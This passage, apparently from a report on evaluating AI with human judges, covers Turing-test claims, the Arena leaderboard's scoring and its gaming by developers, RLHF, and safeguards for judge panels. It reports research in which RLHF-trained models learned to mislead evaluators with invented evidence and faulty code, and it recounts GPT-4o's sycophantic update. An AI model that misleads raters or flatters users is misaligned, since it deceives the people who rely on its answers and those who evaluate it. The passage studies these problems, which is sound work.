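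Some coverage was more careful. The Christian Science Monitor's *Computer program passes Turing test* (2014) asked in its headline whether the program could really think, and Imperial College London reported the objections of Murray Shanahan, one of its computing professors. But the original claim has outlasted the corrections. *Artificial Intelligence and Ophthalmology*, a review article in a medical journal, states without qualification that Goostman passed the test in 2014 and gives 30% as the pass mark.

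The claims of 2025 and 2026 rest on much better evidence. GPT-4.5 with its persona won 185 of 254 games, a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 78%, compared with 19% to 51% for Goostman. The study also had baseline witnesses and a second pool of judges. Jones and Bergen titled their 2025 preprint *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, but in the 2026 journal version they claim only that the models pass "a standard three-party Turing test".

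The headlines still made broader claims. The Week's *AI has passed the Turing test* opens by saying AI systems "can now convince you they are human". It uses The Independent's definition of the test as showing whether a machine has the same intelligence as a person. But Bergen had said in the university's press release that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness and that raw brainpower is no longer the issue.

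The Week's article mentions the persona prompt only near the end, though the university's release listed the drop in performance without it among the key points at the top. A reader who stopped halfway would learn that GPT-4.5 seemed more human than humans 73% of the time, but not that it needed instructions to play a particular teenager or that the judges were all students or paid online workers. The 2014 stories at least mentioned early on that Goostman was supposed to be a 13-year-old boy.

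## Chat leaderboards and training on human ratings

The best-known ranking of chat systems comes from Arena, a website where people compare AI answers and vote for the better one. It began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and later became LMArena. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, Willison (2025) wrote that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by its scores, so developers have a strong reason to please its voters.

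### From votes to scores

A visitor to the site types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one or declares a tie.

The simplest ranking would count how often each model wins. But a model that mostly met weak opponents would look better than it was, as Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, point out. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that people also use to rank players in sports and online games. It gives each system a score, and the chance that a voter prefers A to B depends only on the difference between their scores. On Arena's scale:

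P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400))

Suppose A scores 1,400 and B scores 1,300. The exponent is −100/400, or −0.25, and 10^−0.25 is about 0.56, so A should win 1/1.56 ≈ 64% of the votes. Even with a 100-point lead, A would lose more than a third of the votes. With a ten-point lead, it would win about 51%.

Arena's software looks for the set of scores that best fits all the votes, so it can compare two models that have never faced each other. For example, if a third model, C, has a score of 1,200, the formula predicts that A would beat it 76% of the time. A and C can be compared through their results against B.

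Ranking models on a chat leaderboard only works if a single number can describe how much voters like each model. The method assumes that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A will usually beat C, but differences between voters can make this false. It also assumes that the votes are a fair sample of how each model performs, and developers can bias that sample by choosing which results to publish.

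### Who votes and what they can check

Arena's voters are self-selected. Willison describes them as a "large community of model enthusiasts", but they can't all be enthusiasts, since Arena reports tens of millions of visitors a month, according to UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation*. Arena adjusts its scores because some models appear more often than others, but nobody selects the voters to match the public or the users of any particular product.

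In text comparisons, the voter is normally the person who wrote the prompt, which is an advantage over an outside judge. Someone who asks for a polite email to a landlord knows what the email is for and can tell which draft they would rather send. A programmer can run the code. But people often ask a question because they don't know the answer. A voter who asks about a medicine's side effects can see which answer is clearer, but can't tell whether either leaves out a dangerous side effect without looking it up, which the site doesn't require.

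Since March 2026, Arena has converted 10% of its ordinary chat sessions into comparisons between two models, so some votes now come from people who didn't visit the site to judge models. It began counting these votes in May, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. The prompts tend to be longer and harder, which should make the ranking more useful. However, Arena found that these voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat. Both biases arose from the change in voting conditions, and Arena now estimates them and removes them from the scores.

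### What wins votes

That correction extends a method Arena introduced two years earlier to deal with style. In August 2024 its organizers, then called LMSYS, were trying to explain why the small model GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude models so low. Their *Does style matter?* (2024) measured each answer's length and counted its headings, bold phrases and lists.

For length, LMSYS divided the difference between two answers' lengths by their total length. Lengths are in tokens, the word fragments that language models process. A difference of 20 tokens is about 2% for answers of 500 and 520 tokens (20/1,020), but about 33% for answers of 20 and 40 tokens (20/60). LMSYS added these differences to the Bradley–Terry calculation as extra variables. The calculation estimates how much each style feature helps an answer win, and adjusts the models' scores for those effects.

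Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If LMSYS scaled the features in the usual way, by dividing by the standard deviation, an answer with a length advantage of one standard deviation would win about 56% of votes against an otherwise equal one, which is worth about 43 points on the leaderboard.

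The correction changed some ranks a great deal:

| Model | Original rank | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Three of these models were tied for sixth place before the correction and ranked fourth, eleventh and eighteenth after it, so the corrected ranking would have been much more useful to a customer choosing between them. Claude 3 Opus gained mostly from the control for formatting, although length generally has the larger effect.

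Correcting for length can also remove credit for quality. LMSYS acknowledged that its analysis was observational and that length may be correlated with quality. For example, an answer that shows its reasoning on a maths problem will be longer than one that gives only the result, and it may also deserve to win. To separate the effects of length and quality, researchers would have to lengthen answers at random without improving them. LMSYS said it hoped to run randomized trials.

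The method also can't correct for a feature that nobody has measured. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes how the organizers added emojis and a five-step sentiment scale to the features it corrects for when newer models began to sound more emotional. A developer who wants votes can always look for a feature that the organizers haven't added yet.

A confident tone also affects judges, though it is harder to count than headings. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2024), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo had language models write more and less assertive versions of their answers. People noticed fewer of the factual errors in the assertive ones. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji compared answers with deliberate flaws and found that judges rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or had bad grammar. A judge needs some knowledge of the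 subject to spot a factual error, but not to notice brevity or bad grammar.

### Meta's two versions of Llama 4

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and reported an Arena score of 1417, just below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, testers then noticed that Meta had got that score with a version "optimized for conversationality" and had released a different one.

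Willison (2025) quotes the organizers as saying that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry, labelled "Experimental", was a model customised "to optimize for human preference". They also said that style and tone had been an important factor in its success. They published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons, changed their rules and added the released version to the site.

*Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (The Decoder, 2025) reported that the released version was in 32nd place by 12 April. It also warned that score differences between models were often marginal, so the fall in rank sounds worse than it was. The two versions may also have differed in more than style, so style can't be assumed to explain the whole drop. But anyone who chose Llama 4 because of its Arena score would have downloaded a different model from the one voters had judged.

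### Choosing among private versions

Developers could also test unreleased models on the site under codenames, learn the scores privately and publish only the score of the version they released. Singh and colleagues studied this practice using data on 2 million comparisons and 243 models. They counted 27 private Meta models on the main leaderboard in the run-up to Llama 4, or 43 including the image leaderboard. Google had ten private models on the main leaderboard in the first three months of 2025.

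As with the persona prompts described earlier, the best of many versions may owe its score to luck. Singh and colleagues, a team led mostly by researchers at the AI company Cohere, showed this by submitting one of Cohere's models twice without telling the organizers that the two were identical. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* correctly notes that the two scores were within each other's margin of error. Each score had a margin of about 21 points either way, and a gap of 17 or more would arise by chance about one time in four. But this supports Singh and colleagues' argument as much as it weakens it, because a developer who may discard the lower score can keep one that is higher only by chance.

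The two sides disagreed much more about the size of the benefit. Singh and colleagues' paper is inconsistent, giving a gain of about 100 points from testing ten simulated versions in its summary of results, but about 50 points from testing 20 in its detailed discussion. LMArena objected that the simulated gain depends on how much the researchers assumed the versions varied, and that this assumption was not based on real Arena data. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrived.

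A rough calculation supports LMArena's figure if only luck is considered. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a model's score would have a standard deviation of about 6 points from chance alone. The best of 50 identical models would then score about 14 points too high on average, and new votes would correct the error.

However, versions of a model usually aren't identical. Suppose voters prefer some of Meta's 27 versions to others, and the versions' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. The most popular version would then be about 40 points above the average one, and collecting new votes would not remove that lead. Singh and colleagues found some evidence of such differences when they submitted two versions of a larger Cohere model. Both had done well in internal tests, but they scored 1059 and 1097 on Arena. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about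 one time in 35.

LMArena doesn't regard this kind of gain as a bias. It wrote that any substantial boost must come from real improvements to the model, and The Decoder quotes it as saying that if testing helps models suit millions of people's preferences, "that's a positive thing". This is fair for a ranking of what voters like, but much less convincing if readers take the ranking as a measure of which model is most capable or most often right. Llama 4 shows that a model's popularity with voters can differ greatly from its capability or accuracy.

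Private testing also gives developers data. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with openly available weights had together received 29.7%. The researchers then trained a small model on different mixtures of Arena and other data. When the share of Arena data rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks.

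LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts with an AI judge, so the experiment didn't show a gain with human voters. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its rankings closely match Arena's, with a correlation of 98.6%. That suggests ArenaHard is a good stand-in for human votes when developers built the models without it in mind, but a model trained to score well with an AI judge may not do as well with people. The experiment shows that training on Arena prompts helps a model with similar prompts, but not how many human votes the model would win.

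Both sides had an interest in the result. Cohere, as its researchers acknowledged, competes with the companies it said had an advantage, and LMArena depended on those companies for models.

### The rules in late 2026

Some of Singh and colleagues' recommendations have found their way into Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the policy in force in October 2026. Others have not:

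| Recommendation | Arena's policy in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every private score and forbid withdrawals | Developers get private scores in confidence and may withdraw a model during the test |
| Set a limit on private versions, such as three at a time | Developers may test several versions, "subject to our system's constraints" |
| Give models a fair chance of appearing | Chances are usually equal for public models, with some adjustments |
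| Retire equal shares of open and closed models | No such quota |
| List the models that have been retired | There is a public list |

Since September 2025, Arena has also marked a model's score as "preliminary" if it comes from votes collected before the model's release, until enough new votes arrive. This addresses high scores that are due to luck, but not those that are due to a model suiting the tastes of Arena's voters.

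The rules are stricter about releasing a different model from the one tested. A developer that wants a score listed before general release must confirm in writing that the tested version is identical to the one it will release. Arena removes the score if that turns out to be false. The April version of the policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), let the developer of a public model choose a system prompt, the hidden instructions that come before a conversation. By October the policy no longer included that permission, though it doesn't expressly forbid such prompts. System prompts matter because a page of instructions can change how people judge a model, as GPT-4.5's persona did.

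Arena has become a large business. In June, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Arena's paid evaluation service was bringing in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year. In October the company raised $200 million from investors at a valuation of $3.1 billion. The service sells AI companies a detailed analysis of how their models perform with the site's users. Companies can now buy a professional analysis of what judges like, which Hutchens had to work out by reading old Loebner transcripts. Arena therefore earns its money from companies whose products it ranks, though nothing in these reports suggests that paying customers get better scores.

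### Different voters, different rankings

Developers can learn from Arena what one group of voters likes. To measure how much the results depend on the group, researchers need to know who cast each vote. Prolific, the recruitment website, collects this information for its leaderboard, HUMAINE, which covers people in Britain and the United States.

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) compares each model's rank within a group of voters with its rank overall:

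| Voters divided by | Average change in rank |
|---|---|
| Age | 2.8 places |
| Political affiliation | 1.5 places |
| Ethnicity | 1.3 places |

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did better the older the voters were, and it came first among older voters in both countries. Voters aged 55 or over also declared ties more often, in 12.5% of comparisons, compared with 9.7% for those aged 18 to 34.

Some of the change in rank is probably noise, because each group casts fewer votes than the whole panel and many models have similar scores. HUMAINE had 174,000 votes on 33 models. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) limited the data to 15 models and split it by ethnicity, which left the smallest group with only 1,392 votes, or about 13 for each of the 105 possible pairs of models. A few people changing their minds could easily move a model by a place or two. Still, noise alone would not obviously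 explain why age mattered about twice as much as ethnicity, or why Gemini's rank improved steadily with age.

Disagreement between groups can do more than move a model up or down. Imagine three groups of equal size:

- Students prefer A to B and B to C.
- Parents prefer B to C and C to A.
- Pensioners prefer C to A and A to B.

If two-thirds of voters prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A, no model beats both of the others, and the Bradley–Terry calculation gives all three the same score. A reader would conclude that people find the models equally good, even though every voter in this example has a clear favourite. Real groups are unlikely to disagree this neatly, but a separate ranking for each group would reveal such a pattern, which a combined ranking hides.

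The PRISM dataset, published in 2024 by Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, covers a wider range of people. It contains 8,011 conversations between 21 language models and 1,500 participants from 75 countries, and a survey of each participant's background and opinions. The participants chose what to talk about within broad limits, and different groups tended to raise different subjects, which makes their ratings harder to compare. If older people ask more about politics and younger people ask more about relationships, the two groups may prefer different models because the models have different strengths. To isolate the effect of the raters, an evaluator has to show every group the same conversations.

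### Specialists and laypeople

In November 2025, Arena also introduced Arena Expert, which ranks models on the 5.5% of prompts with the greatest depth and specificity, and eight further leaderboards for fields such as medicine and law. Arena selects these votes by the prompt, not the voter, so the judges may not be experts. A medical student who can't solve an exam question can paste it into the site and vote for whichever answer looks more convincing, and that vote will count towards the expert ranking.

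In medicine, the difference can be serious. In *People over-trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues showed 300 laypeople answers to medical questions, some written by doctors on a health website and the rest by a language model. Physicians had sorted the model's answers by high or low accuracy.

The participants couldn't reliably tell which answers came from doctors. They rated the accurate AI answers as more valid, trustworthy and complete than the doctors' answers. But they rated the inaccurate AI answers about as highly as the doctors', and many said they would follow the advice. On a leaderboard with these people as voters, an accurate model would have had very little advantage over an inaccurate one.

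The physicians judged accuracy and the laypeople gave their impressions, so the two groups weren't answering quite the same question. Patients know better than specialists whether an explanation is clear or upsetting, and a panel of cardiologists might choose an answer that patients couldn't follow. For a medical chatbot, it would make sense to have specialists judge whether the advice is right and patients judge whether they understood it, and to report the two results separately. If the scores were combined, an appealing style could make up for bad advice.

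### When ratings become the reward

Most developers also use human ratings to train their models, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In standard RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. This training usually uses the same Bradley–Terry formula as the leaderboard. The developers then adjust the chatbot so that the reward model gives its answers higher scores.

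This process doesn't require anyone to establish which answer is true. If raters can't tell, the reward model still learns to favor the answers they choose.

Suppose a chatbot can give a correct but hesitant answer or a wrong but confident one. Raters who can check the answers always choose the correct one, while raters who can't check choose the confident one 70% of the time. If only 20% of raters can check, the wrong answer wins 0.8 × 70% = 56% of comparisons, and training will make the chatbot more likely to give it. If 40% can check, the wrong answer wins only 42%, and training will favor the correct answer. The wrong answer wins most comparisons whenever fewer than about 29% of raters can check. The chatbot and the training method are the same in both cases, so the raters' skill determines which answer the chatbot learns to give.

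Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens in practice. They compared small language models before and after RLHF on two tasks, answering questions about long passages and writing programs. Human evaluators had between three and ten minutes to decide whether each answer was correct. Because both tasks had known solutions, the researchers could check the evaluators' judgments.

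After training, the models were better at convincing the evaluators but no better at the tasks, although nobody had told them to mislead anyone. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted as correct rose by 24.1 percentage points for the reading questions and 18.3 points for the programs. On the reading questions, the models learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. In programming, they produced faulty code that passed the simple tests the evaluators thought of, and their code became harder to read.

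The models were small and the evaluators were in a hurry, so those figures are weak evidence of how often a current system misleads a careful reader. But the mechanism doesn't depend on model size, and ordinary users are often in a hurry too.

In another experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded the models only for correct answers or for programs that passed every test. Correctness went up, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell. On the reading questions, the training did not reward better explanations, and evaluators often said they were unsure. A model trained this way could therefore easily lose votes to a less accurate one. Developers also can't use this reward for most conversations, because many questions, such as how to deal with a difficult relative, have no list of correct answers.

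### The over-agreeable GPT-4o

OpenAI ran into this problem publicly on 25 April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI explained the mistake in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. It also noted that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. This is the company's own diagnosis, and it doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the ratings alone.

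Before the release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and its automated tests also looked good. Some of its expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI went with the users and the automated tests, and later wrote that this was the wrong call. A few experienced testers had noticed something that a much larger number of ordinary users had missed or even liked.

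Later research suggests enjoyment is the more likely explanation. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when the users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their lives, people who talked to a flattering model became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more eager to use it again.

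More careful raters wouldn't necessarily help with this. The participants knew more about their own quarrels than any outside expert could, but they were being flattered and had heard only one side. The friend they had quarrelled with would probably have given a quite different rating.

Arena has started to supplement its votes with measures that don't rely on people's stated preferences. Since June 2026 it has ranked AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with software tools, partly by how users behave, such as whether they download the finished file or have to correct the agent. In October it added an Alignment Index, which checks for unauthorized actions, false attributions and false claims that work is finished, all of which a voter could easily miss. UA.News reports that several OpenAI models led the preliminary ranking and Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth.

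These measures still need a judge. On 12 October, Arena replaced its rules for deciding whether an agent's command had failed, because the rules had flagged some correct actions as failures and missed some real failures. A language model now decides, and many agents' scores changed as a result.

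## Safeguards: recruiting, checking and protecting a panel

An evaluator can prevent many of the failures described so far, but every precaution takes money or time or reduces privacy, and there is little evidence for some of them. This table lists eight precautions in the order an evaluator would take them.

| Step | Failure it prevents | Main cost | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. State the claim and the pool of judges beforehand | Picking the pool with the best headline | Freedom to change the plan | Mostly argument |
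| 2. Recruit in strata and report each one | An average that is true of nobody | More judges | Good evidence |
| 3. Admit skilled judges by a test on known cases | Experts in name only | Screening | Some evidence for readers, none for interrogators |
| 4. Pay for correct verdicts | Careless guessing | Bonuses, and a temptation to cheat | Argument only |
| 5. Hide judges and questions from developers | A system fitted to the panel | Developers can't check that the panel is fair | Evidence from contests |
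| 6. Fix the version, and disclose the prompt and the number of variants tried | Lucky or unrepeatable results | Some companies will refuse | Good evidence |
| 7. Publish the transcripts | Mistakes that nobody can find | Privacy, and free lessons for developers | Good evidence |
| 8. Repeat with new judges | Results that have gone out of date | A second test | Some evidence |

### The claim and the strata

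Jones and Bergen, Segersven and Henttonen, and Temtsin and colleagues all preregistered their studies, filing their plans before collecting data. Segersven and Henttonen then had to report that their prediction had failed. Without such a record, an evaluator can choose which pool of judges to report after seeing the results. If six pools are all guessing, there is a 26% probability that at least one will differ from chance at the usual 5% level, and the evaluator could report only that one. Nobody has shown by experiment that preregistration makes these tests more accurate, but it takes very little effort.

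The evaluator should also decide beforehand what counts as grounds for discarding a game. Temtsin and colleagues dropped ten of their 84 games, eight of them because participants had misunderstood their roles. Five of the ten were human–machine games. If the judges had been wrong in all five, they would still have been right in 36 of 42 human–machine games (86%), so the exclusions hardly affected the result, but five games could change the result of a closer test.

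A stratum is a group that the evaluator recruits to a fixed size and analyses separately, such as 50 people over 60. The best argument for using strata comes from the San Diego study. With the plain prompt, LLaMA won 33 of its 70 games against Prolific workers (47%) but only 14 of 53 against students (26%). The combined rate of 38% hides this difference. An evaluator who recruited only Prolific workers would have found no significant difference from chance, while one who recruited only students would have found that the machine clearly failed.

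Dividing a panel into more strata makes the result for each one less precise, because each has fewer verdicts. With 50 verdicts, a 95% confidence interval extends about 14 percentage points either way, and halving that margin takes 200 verdicts. Two or three strata that matter to the claim are therefore better than a dozen that might matter.

### Testing the skilled judges

People's descriptions of their own knowledge have been a poor guide to their accuracy, so candidates should judge some cases with known answers. Suppose each candidate sees 20 pairs of conversations and must get 15 right. Someone who guesses has about a 2% chance of passing, and someone who is right 80% of the time has about an 80% chance. If 20 of 200 candidates are that good and the rest are guessing, about 16 good judges and four guessers will pass. A second test of the same length would remove nearly all the remaining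 guessers, along with about three of the good judges.

The last four expert readers whom Russell and colleagues recruited by background all turned out to be good, but four people are too few to justify skipping the measurement of skill. Each expert cost the researchers $865 over the five experiments, so a small skilled panel is affordable. The experts also had to explain every verdict in writing, partly to make sure they read the articles. Russell and colleagues cite an earlier study in which online workers got through long texts in seconds.

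A judge who passes an admission test may still do badly against newer models. The expert who missed most of o1-pro's articles would have easily passed a test based on GPT-4o. The known cases should therefore come from the newest models available. Some should be live conversations, because a candidate can be good at reading transcripts but bad at thinking of questions. The evidence for this safeguard comes from articles rather than conversations, so it is not yet known whether such a test would identify good interrogators.

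### Paying for correct verdicts

Most studies pay people for taking part. The Finnish participants, for example, entered a draw for four €50 gift cards. A bonus for each correct verdict should discourage careless guessing, but none of these studies compared judges with and without one.

A badly designed bonus could make judging worse. If three witnesses in four are machines, a judge in a two-party test can collect 75% of the bonuses by always answering "machine". In a three-party test, guessing earns only half of them. The evaluator should pay judges only after their last game, since a bonus after each game reveals the answer, and feedback changes how people judge. Human witnesses also need a bonus for each game in which the judge recognises them as human. Otherwise they will give bored replies, which helps the machine.

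Money also gives online judges a reason to paste the conversation into an AI detector. Temtsin and colleagues object to online tests partly because experimenters can't control the players' surroundings. Bringing judges into a supervised room solves this, but it makes the panel smaller and limits it to people who live nearby.

### Keeping developers away from the panel

Hutchens won the Loebner Prize after a month's work that began with old transcripts, so developers can benefit from knowing what judges do. More recently, when o1-pro was told to avoid the clues that Russell and colleagues' experts looked for, the detector GPTZero caught only 47% of its articles, down from 77%, but the experts' majority vote still caught all 30.

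The post *Does the Adversarial Turing Test Exist?* proposes new questions for every test, written under a confidentiality agreement, and a supervising committee with no employees of AI companies. It would also require the system to be the standard product, with no special training for the test.

The evaluator also needs held-out judges, people the developer had no chance to study or tune a system against. In practice, this requires one panel for trying out prompts and another for the final test. Jones and Bergen did roughly this, choosing their prompt in an exploratory study before recruiting students and Prolific workers.

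Test questions can leak to the developer if it runs the model on its own servers, because every question a judge types passes through them. Segersven and Henttonen avoided this by using a copy of OpenAI's model in the University of Helsinki's own cloud environment, where conversations aren't used for further training. An evaluator who can't arrange that should assume the developer may see the questions, and write new ones for the next test.

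### Versions, transcripts and repeats

Jones and Bergen disclosed that they had tried five prompts and seven models, so readers can work out how much luck might have contributed to their choice. They could not keep the model version fixed, because OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 before the 15-minute replication. But an evaluator can keep a copy of an open model such as LLaMA and test it again in five years.

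Some companies will refuse to reveal a prompt that they regard as a trade secret. The Finnish method offers a way round this. Segersven and Henttonen gave ChatGPT 5.2 the description of the experiment that the human participants received, had it write a prompt from that description, and published the prompt. Anyone can repeat the procedure with another model or in another language.

Published transcripts let other people find mistakes. Jones and Bergen put their conversations online, and without them researchers could not have shown that GPTZero caught what the San Diego interrogators had missed. But developers can read published transcripts too, the transcripts may end up in a model's training data, and they can contain private matters, especially when friends judge friends. Testers can solve the first problem by publishing after the test and changing the questions. To protect privacy, Segersven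 and Henttonen published their figures but supply the original Finnish conversations only on request.

A published result also becomes outdated, because people learn about machines and the machines change. When an evaluator repeats a test with new judges and a new system, either could change the score. Evaluators can separate the two effects by including one unchanged system in every test. If accuracy against that system rises from 50% to 65% while accuracy against the latest one stays at 50%, the judges have improved, and the machines have improved enough to offset it.

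### Pooling the verdicts

If several judges read the same conversation, the evaluator can take a majority vote. Suppose five judges are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently. The chance that at least three are right is

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 84%

The three terms are the chances that exactly three, exactly four and all five judges are right. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, the same sum gives about 32%. Larger panels exaggerate the effect:

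| Each judge alone | Majority of 5 | Majority of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 84% | 98% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 32% | 15% |

Pooling votes improves accuracy only when the judges beat chance. Finnish judges who relied on colloquial language were right in two of the 17 cases where they reached a decision. If five such judges voted independently, their majority verdict would be right about 1% of the time.

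Independence is hard to achieve because people share habits. Suppose the machine writes stiffly in three-quarters of conversations, and each judge is right 90% of the time in those. In the rest it uses slang, and each judge is right only 10% of the time. Each judge still averages 70%, but a majority of five will be right in almost all of the stiff conversations and almost none of the slangy ones. That comes to about 75% overall, compared with 84% if the judges' errors were independent. Adding more judges with the same habit cannot raise it above 75%.

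Something like this may explain the one article that Russell and colleagues' experts got wrong. The three experts who voted for a human author paid the most attention to vocabulary and sentence structure, and this article, by o1-pro, had too few clues of either kind. An evaluator who wants a strong panel should choose people who look for different things, even if that means passing over a slightly more accurate judge. The evaluator should still report individual verdicts, because a bank customer talking to a chatbot judges it alone, without four other people whose votes could correct a mistake.

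### The Kurzweil–Kapor bet

In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $20,000, payable to charity, that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The Long Now Foundation administers the bet. The rules are in Kurzweil (2002), *A wager on the Turing test*.

A committee of three runs the test. Kurzweil and Kapor each fill one seat, and those two members choose a third with a middle position. The committee picks three judges and three human witnesses whom the judges don't know. Each judge then interviews the computer and all three humans for two hours apiece, which makes 24 hours of interviews in one trial. The computer has to pass in two ways:

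- At least two of the three judges must call it human.
- The judges also rank the four candidates from least to most human. The computer's median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two of the humans.

Two hours is far longer than judges have had in most studies, and the ranking provides a comparison with real people. Giving Kapor, the sceptic, a seat on the committee is also a good idea, because he has every reason to insist on good judges.

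In the arguments published with their wager, *Bet 1*, Kapor and Kurzweil (2002) both assumed a capable judge. Kurzweil wrote of a "competent" one and Kapor of a "smart judge bent on exposing it". But the rules don't require judges to pass a test of skill, and the committee need only use "its best judgment". Kurzweil also didn't require anyone to disclose the computer's prompt, say how many versions they had tried, or publish the transcripts, though the committee could add such rules.

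The worst gap concerns how the trials combine. A session has at least three, but there is no rule about how many the computer must pass. Suppose that each judge has a 30% chance of being fooled, independently of the others. The computer will then fool at least two judges in about 22% of trials. Leaving the ranking aside, its chance of success over three trials depends on the missing rule:

| Trials it must pass | Chance of success |
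|---|---|
| All three | 1% |
| At least two | 12% |
| At least one | 52% |

Kurzweil can also call for earlier sessions if he raises the money, although the foundation needn't hold more than two before the final one in 2029. Each extra session gives a computer another chance to pass, and luck will play a large part in every session because a trial's 24 hours of interviews yield only three verdicts on the computer.

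Only a test that the foundation arranges can settle the bet, so the San Diego results don't count, according to the Manifold prediction market question *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* Forecasters on Metaculus nevertheless favour Kurzweil. On Barnett's (2020) question, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, they gave a computer an 85% chance of passing as of October 2025.

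### The forecasters' rules

Metaculus also has questions about other Turing tests, whose rules must be precise enough for someone to declare an answer. The strictest-sounding is *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), whose median forecast in October 2025 was May 2029. "Long" means the AI communicates with judges for at least two hours. "Informed" means the judges and human witnesses all have an expert understanding of current AI and its weaknesses, and "adversarial" means they all do their best to stop the machine from passing.

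The pass mark is much weaker than the title implies. At least half of the judges must rate the AI as more human than at least 20% of the human witnesses. With five human witnesses, the AI has to beat only one of them for half of the judges. It would still pass if the other half correctly named it as the impostor, although random guessing among the six candidates would be right only 17% of the time. With one human witness, the rule is the familiar requirement to win half the games. An organizer could therefore make the test easier by recruiting more human witnesses.

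There is no minimum number of judges, and it isn't clear whether the two hours apply to each judge or to the whole test. The expertise rule concerns judges' knowledge of AI, which has been a poor predictor of their accuracy, so a detection test would be a better requirement.

Metaculus's question about the first "general AI system" includes a two-hour adversarial test among several other tasks, such as assembling a model car. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* records the wording as of March 2026. Participants may exchange pictures and sound as well as text, and the judges are told to ask difficult questions that favour the humans. The AI must pass "reliably", but a single demonstration is enough if the Metaculus administrators think the test is well designed. The wording does not specify the number of judges, their skill or the pass mark. In the version copied by Manifold's *When will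 the first general AI system be devised*, which may be older, a "confident credible statement" from the developers would also settle the question without a panel.

A third question, on "weakly general" AI, uses the standard for the Loebner Prize's silver medal. *On the Loebner Silver Prize*, a post on LessWrong, reconstructs the format from the 2018 contest. Four judges each questioned a program and a human for 25 minutes, and a program had to fool half of the judges. Four judges are too few for a reliable result. If each is right 70% of the time, a program will still fool at least two of them in 35% of contests. The post also suggests that even a perfect imitation would sometimes fail by chance. If the judges could only guess, it would fail 31% of the time.

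| Rules | Judges | Time with each judge | Selection of judges | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil–Kapor bet | 3 per trial | 2 hours | Committee's choice | Fool 2 of 3, and rank level with or above 2 of 3 humans |
| Long, informed, adversarial test | Not fixed | Unclear, 2 hours in all | Expert understanding of AI | Half of judges rate it above 20% of humans |
| First general AI system | Not fixed | Unclear, a 2-hour test | Not fixed | One well-designed demonstration |
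| Loebner silver medal | 4 | 25 minutes | Organizers' choice | Fool half of the judges |

### Help for judges

If machines become too good for unaided people to detect, judges could use machines to help them. The bet appears to forbid this, because judges must meet Kurzweil's definition of a human, which excludes anyone whose intelligence has been enhanced by machine intelligence, including an external computer.

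Russell and colleagues tested GPT-4o as an assistant for judges, giving it the guidebook of their experts' clues and having it reason step by step about each article. It caught every ordinary GPT-4o article and 26 of 30 by o1-pro, but only one of the 30 in which o1-pro was avoiding those clues. A judge who trusted this assistant would have done worst when a developer was trying to deceive them. Pangram, a commercial detector, caught 27 of the 30 articles that avoided the clues. A version designed for disguised text caught 29, but it also wrongly flagged three of the 30 human articles.

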